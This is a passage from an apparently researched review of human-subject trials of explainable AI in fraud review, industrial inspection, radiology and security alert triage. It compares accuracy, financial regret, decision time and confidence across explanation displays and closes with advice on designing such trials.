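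Part of the drop in accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0% came from the higher share of fraud in the second group of payments. The published rates imply that 46% of the payments in the first group were fraudulent, compared with 53% in the second. The analysts approved most payments, so they were bound to make more mistakes in a group with more fraud. If half of each group had been fraudulent, the same error rates would have given accuracies of about 60% and 53%.

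The last column keeps each group's error rates but changes the share of fraud:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.15 \times \text{fraud caught} + 0.85 \times (1 - \text{legitimate payments declined})$$

Showing only the payment details now ranks fourth instead of first, behind all three explainers, although the analysts' error rates have not changed. With explanations, the analysts declined fewer legitimate payments, which matters more when most payments are legitimate. This calculation assumes that they would have behaved the same way with less fraud in the queue, which may not be true. Still, a researcher who reported only the accuracy on the artificial mix could easily have recommended the wrong display.

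### The second trial

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under conditions closer to their job. The 2024 version, published at the AAAI conference, reports the same results.

The trial kept the real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 payments for each kind of display. Analysts could approve a payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The trial also measured mistakes in money, because a retailer loses more from a mistake on a large order than on a small one, and more from missing a fraud than from wrongly declining a customer.

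Two of the seven displays contained placebo explanations. One listed six of the model's features chosen at random. The other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the card number or whether the amount contained a 4, and coloured each one at random to mark it as a sign of fraud or of a legitimate payment.

### What a mistake costs

The measure of loss is percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost, which Martin and colleagues also calculated for their simulated analysts:

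$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,D + \alpha F}{(1+\lambda)\,L}$$

Here $D$ is the total value of the legitimate orders that analysts declined, $F$ is the value of the frauds they approved, and $L$ is the value of all the legitimate orders. The other symbols describe the retailer's business:

- $\lambda = 3$ is the customer's future business, as a multiple of the current order.
- $\beta = 0.5$ is the chance of losing the current sale after a wrong refusal. Otherwise the customer pays another way.
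- $\delta = 0.1$ is the chance of losing the customer's future business as well.
- $\alpha = 3$ is the cost of a missed fraud, as a multiple of the order. It includes the goods, card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

Amarasinghe and colleagues give $\alpha$ as −3, but their formula adds it as a loss, so a negative value would make missed frauds reduce the regret. Their results fit a value of 3. With that value, and if all orders were the same size, the error rates they report for the score-only display would give a regret of about 9%, close to the published 8.9%. With −3, the regret would be negative.

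Suppose ten customers place legitimate orders of $100 each. Each order is worth $100 now and $300 later, so the possible revenue is $4,000. Wrongly declining one order costs

$$0.5 \times \$100 + 0.1 \times \$300 = \$80$$

which is 2% of the possible revenue. Approving one fraudulent order of $100 costs $300, or 7.5%.

With these costs, an analyst should decline an order when the chance of fraud is above about 21%, even though an order just above that threshold is much more likely to be legitimate. Approving every payment would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than the analysts achieved with any of the seven displays. But if all orders were the same size, it would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost with any display.

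### Loss and decision time

The researchers assumed that the senior colleague always makes the right decision, and they added 600 seconds for each escalated payment. The last column excludes this added time, so it shows roughly how long the three analysts themselves spent.

| Information shown | Loss (PDR) | Accuracy | Payments escalated | Average time (seconds) | Time without escalations (seconds) |
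|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| Also SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| Also LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
| Also irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

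The loss and the time have to be read together, because an analyst who escalated everything would have a loss of zero but take more than ten minutes per payment.

The score saved 28 seconds per payment, about 22 of them through fewer escalations. It also raised accuracy significantly, by 5.6 percentage points, but hardly changed the loss. The analysts had mainly stopped declining legitimate orders, which is the cheaper kind of mistake, and they still missed about half of the fraud.

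Explanations gave no detectable improvement over the score alone in loss, accuracy or escalations. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds per payment (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter by 14 (p = 0.03). LIME slowed them by 6 seconds, which was not statistically significant. At 16 extra seconds per payment, a queue of 1,000 payments would take over four hours longer to review.

LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest financial loss. The differences are too uncertain to show that LIME is worse than the other explainers, but selecting an explainer by accuracy would have led to a different choice than selecting by financial loss.

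Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their results as drastically different from those of the first trial, partly because they say the explanations significantly improved accuracy in that trial. But Jesus and colleagues had reported that this improvement was not significant. The trials conflict most clearly over the score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second.

### More confidence without better decisions

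After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence and whether they had enough information, both from 1 to 5.

| Information shown | Completely sure of the decision (5) | Enough information (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 12% | 43% |
| Details and score | 24% | 54% |
| Also SHAP | 27% | 64% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% |
| Also LIME | 36% | 68% |

The increases in confidence with LIME and TreeInterpreter were statistically significant. But the escalation rate didn't fall, as it should have if the analysts had really needed less help. LIME got the highest ratings in this trial, although the same three people had liked it least in the first, where the questions were about the explanation itself.

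The analysts were less confident with the placebos than with the real explanations. They also rated their information as worse with the placebos than with the score alone, even though they had the same score and payment details in both cases. So they noticed that the placebos were poor, but their decisions were about as good. Ratings can therefore distinguish a sensible explanation from a silly one without measuring whether either is useful.

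The analysts recognised the placebos as poor, so the placebos didn't fully control for the effect of having something extra to read. A real explanation taken from a different payment might work better, because it would look more plausible but still describe the wrong payment.

### Three analysts, one after another

Both trials relied on three analysts. They were all the analysts available at the partner organisation, so the trials represent that workplace. Amarasinghe and colleagues still found the slowdown after adjusting for differences between the three. This makes it less likely that one unusual person caused the result, but analysts elsewhere may still use explanations differently.

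The analysts also saw the payment details first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. Practice can't easily explain the slowdown, because it should have made the analysts faster on later payments. It may explain some of the rise in confidence, though not the drop when the placebos appeared.

The analysts were faster on average with random features than with SHAP because they escalated fewer payments. Excluding escalations, they spent about as long on payments with random features as on those with SHAP, and longer on those with irrelevant facts. These times don't support the researchers' suggestion that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos.

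One analyst double-checked the explanations carefully. The researchers think some of this checking happened only because of the experiment, in which case the slowdown in daily work would be smaller. The analysts also got no feedback on their mistakes. They normally receive it, and might have used it to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

The lack of a detectable gain doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. With 500 payments per display, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is about 5 percentage points. The share of fraud caught is much less certain, because each set of 500 included only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% with SHAP. This difference is compatible with SHAP making them catch anywhere from 27 fewer frauds in every 100 to 5 more.

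### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments in which explanations did help professionals. In the first, 48 Siemens factory workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the second, 113 radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen part of each group also saw a heatmap explaining the score.

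The table uses balanced accuracy, the average of people's accuracy on defective and sound products, or on X-rays with and without lesions. People therefore can't score well by always choosing the more common answer.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
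| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The improvements in balanced accuracy were statistically significant, and the heatmaps didn't slow people down. The workers followed more correct outputs and overruled more wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. The radiologists also followed more correct outputs, but they overruled fewer wrong ones. They found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps, so their balanced accuracy improved only because they reported fewer lesions in healthy lungs.

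The AI system alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the factory images. Workers who saw only the system's score did worse than that, while workers who also saw the heatmap did 0.7 percentage points better. Most of the heatmap's benefit therefore came from offsetting the mistakes workers added when they had only the score. A factory would have to decide whether a 0.7-point gain over the system alone justifies having a person inspect every product.

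Heatmaps may have helped here, when lists of features didn't help the fraud analysts, because they are easier to check. A worker can check a heatmap at a glance by comparing the highlighted spot with the factory's picture of a faultless product, while checking six features of a payment means searching through addresses, devices and past orders. Another possible reason is that the fraud analysts saw only the payments the model was least certain about, where the explanations may have been least informative. No experiment has separated these possibilities, and neither of Senoner's experiments had a placebo heatmap.

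### What the fraud analysts asked for

In interviews after the second trial, the analysts said explanations could point them to relevant parts of the record. But one stopped using the explanations if they didn't make sense, and worked faster that way. Another expected to become faster only after learning to trust the explanations.

The analysts wanted explanations that they could easily check against the rest of the data and their team's usual reasons for a decision. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments. One suggested putting all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling. The 24 professionals who reviewed cryptocurrency cases for Na and colleagues similarly complained that they had to work out what the account holder was trying to do from lists of features.

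These requests suggest using explanations to rearrange or shorten the record instead of adding another panel to it. *ContextBuddy* tested a similar idea with 13 participants, nearly all of them new to intrusion alerts. Participants classified network connections as harmless or as particular types of attack. In one condition, they saw every feature. In the other, an assistant chose which groups of features to show, such as packet counts or message contents. SHAP explanations were available in both conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of selecting information, not of adding an explanation.

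| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Trust in the explanations (average rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 65.4% | 187 | 5.23 |
| Features chosen by the assistant | 86.5% | 142 | 4.95 |
| Assistant's choice, with the option to add more | 65.4% | 183 | 4.94 |

The assistant's selection of features significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.008) and saved 45 seconds per alert. Participants trusted the explanations slightly more when they saw all the features, even though they made more mistakes in that condition. The benefit disappeared when participants could add features back, but this condition always came last, so they may have been tired.

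Each of the 13 participants classified only four alerts per condition, for a total of 52 decisions per condition. The assistant's selection of features raised the number of correct decisions to 45, from 34 with all the features. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers were on false alarms, which nobody classified correctly with all the features. Help with false alarms would be especially valuable in practice, but each participant saw just one per condition, from a pool of two, so a single case could account for much of the improvement.

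The assistant had learned from simulated analysts (programs trained to classify alerts) what to select. Experienced analysts might find that it hid something they needed.

### Newer studies with professionals

Large language models have made explanations for analysts much easier to produce, but controlled trials of those explanations have lagged behind. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) still lists as missing a controlled study of whether written case summaries improve reviewers' accuracy and speed, and whether they increase disagreement or overreliance. The review also calls for comparing free-form explanations with ones based on attributions or the output of software tools, to find out how often auditors notice fabricated reasons.

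*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study of 45 security analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common topic was understanding commands, at 31% of queries. The study is good evidence of what analysts choose to use a language model for, but it doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

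The same survey describes LogPrompt, a system that uses a language model to find and explain anomalies in computer logs. Six experts rated its explanations 4.19 to 4.50 out of 5 on average, but its F1 score for detecting anomalies as they occurred was at most 0.45. An analyst using such a system could receive many well-written explanations of false alarms.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) is closer in subject to the fraud trials and uses an actual anomaly detector, Isolation Forest, with SHAP explanations for internal auditors. It reports that experts judged the explanations to have improved confidence in decisions and the quality of documentation. Better documentation can itself be useful to an auditor, but higher confidence is weaker evidence that the explanations help, since the fraud analysts also became more confident without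 making better decisions.

### Planning a trial for an anomaly detector

A trial should change one thing at a time. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of five anaesthetists who used a system with SHAP explanations to predict dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. They predicted these more accurately with the system than without it, but nobody tested them with the system's predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Four displays are enough to avoid this problem.

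| Display | What the comparison with the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| The record and the alert | |
| Also the anomaly score | The value of the score |
| Also a placebo explanation | The effect of having something more to read |
| The real explanation instead of the placebo | The value of the explanation's content |

Comparing the last display with the second also gives the total effect of adding explanations, including any time they add. If the same people see all four displays, the researcher should show them in random order so that practice and tiredness affect the results for each display equally.

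It helps to know what the analysts get wrong before building any of this. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends a pilot without explanations, so that researchers can choose explanations that supply what people's judgements lack. In one experiment it reanalyses, people were poor at recognising deceptive texts unaided, and all three kinds of explanation helped. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their fraud model relied on the same signals as the analysts, which would have left the explanations little to add.

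The queue should contain the same proportion of false alarms as the analysts' real work, and the researcher should agree on the cost of each kind of mistake with the people who bear it. These costs can change. The fraud analysts said their managers' priorities depend on the client and the season, with different demands around Black Friday, for example. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore recalculated the loss with many other costs, such as counting a missed fraud as one to six times the value of the order. None of these produced a significant difference between the displays.

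The researcher should also decide in advance how large an improvement would be worth having, because this determines the size of the trial. To measure a difference in the share of fraud caught to within 5 percentage points, the fraud trial would have needed about 760 frauds per display, found among roughly 5,100 payments. Reviewing those payments at 48 seconds each would take nearly 70 hours per display. If only 5% of a detector's alerts were real, the same precision would take about 15,000 alerts per display, unless the researcher added real anomalies to part of the trial and corrected for them afterwards.
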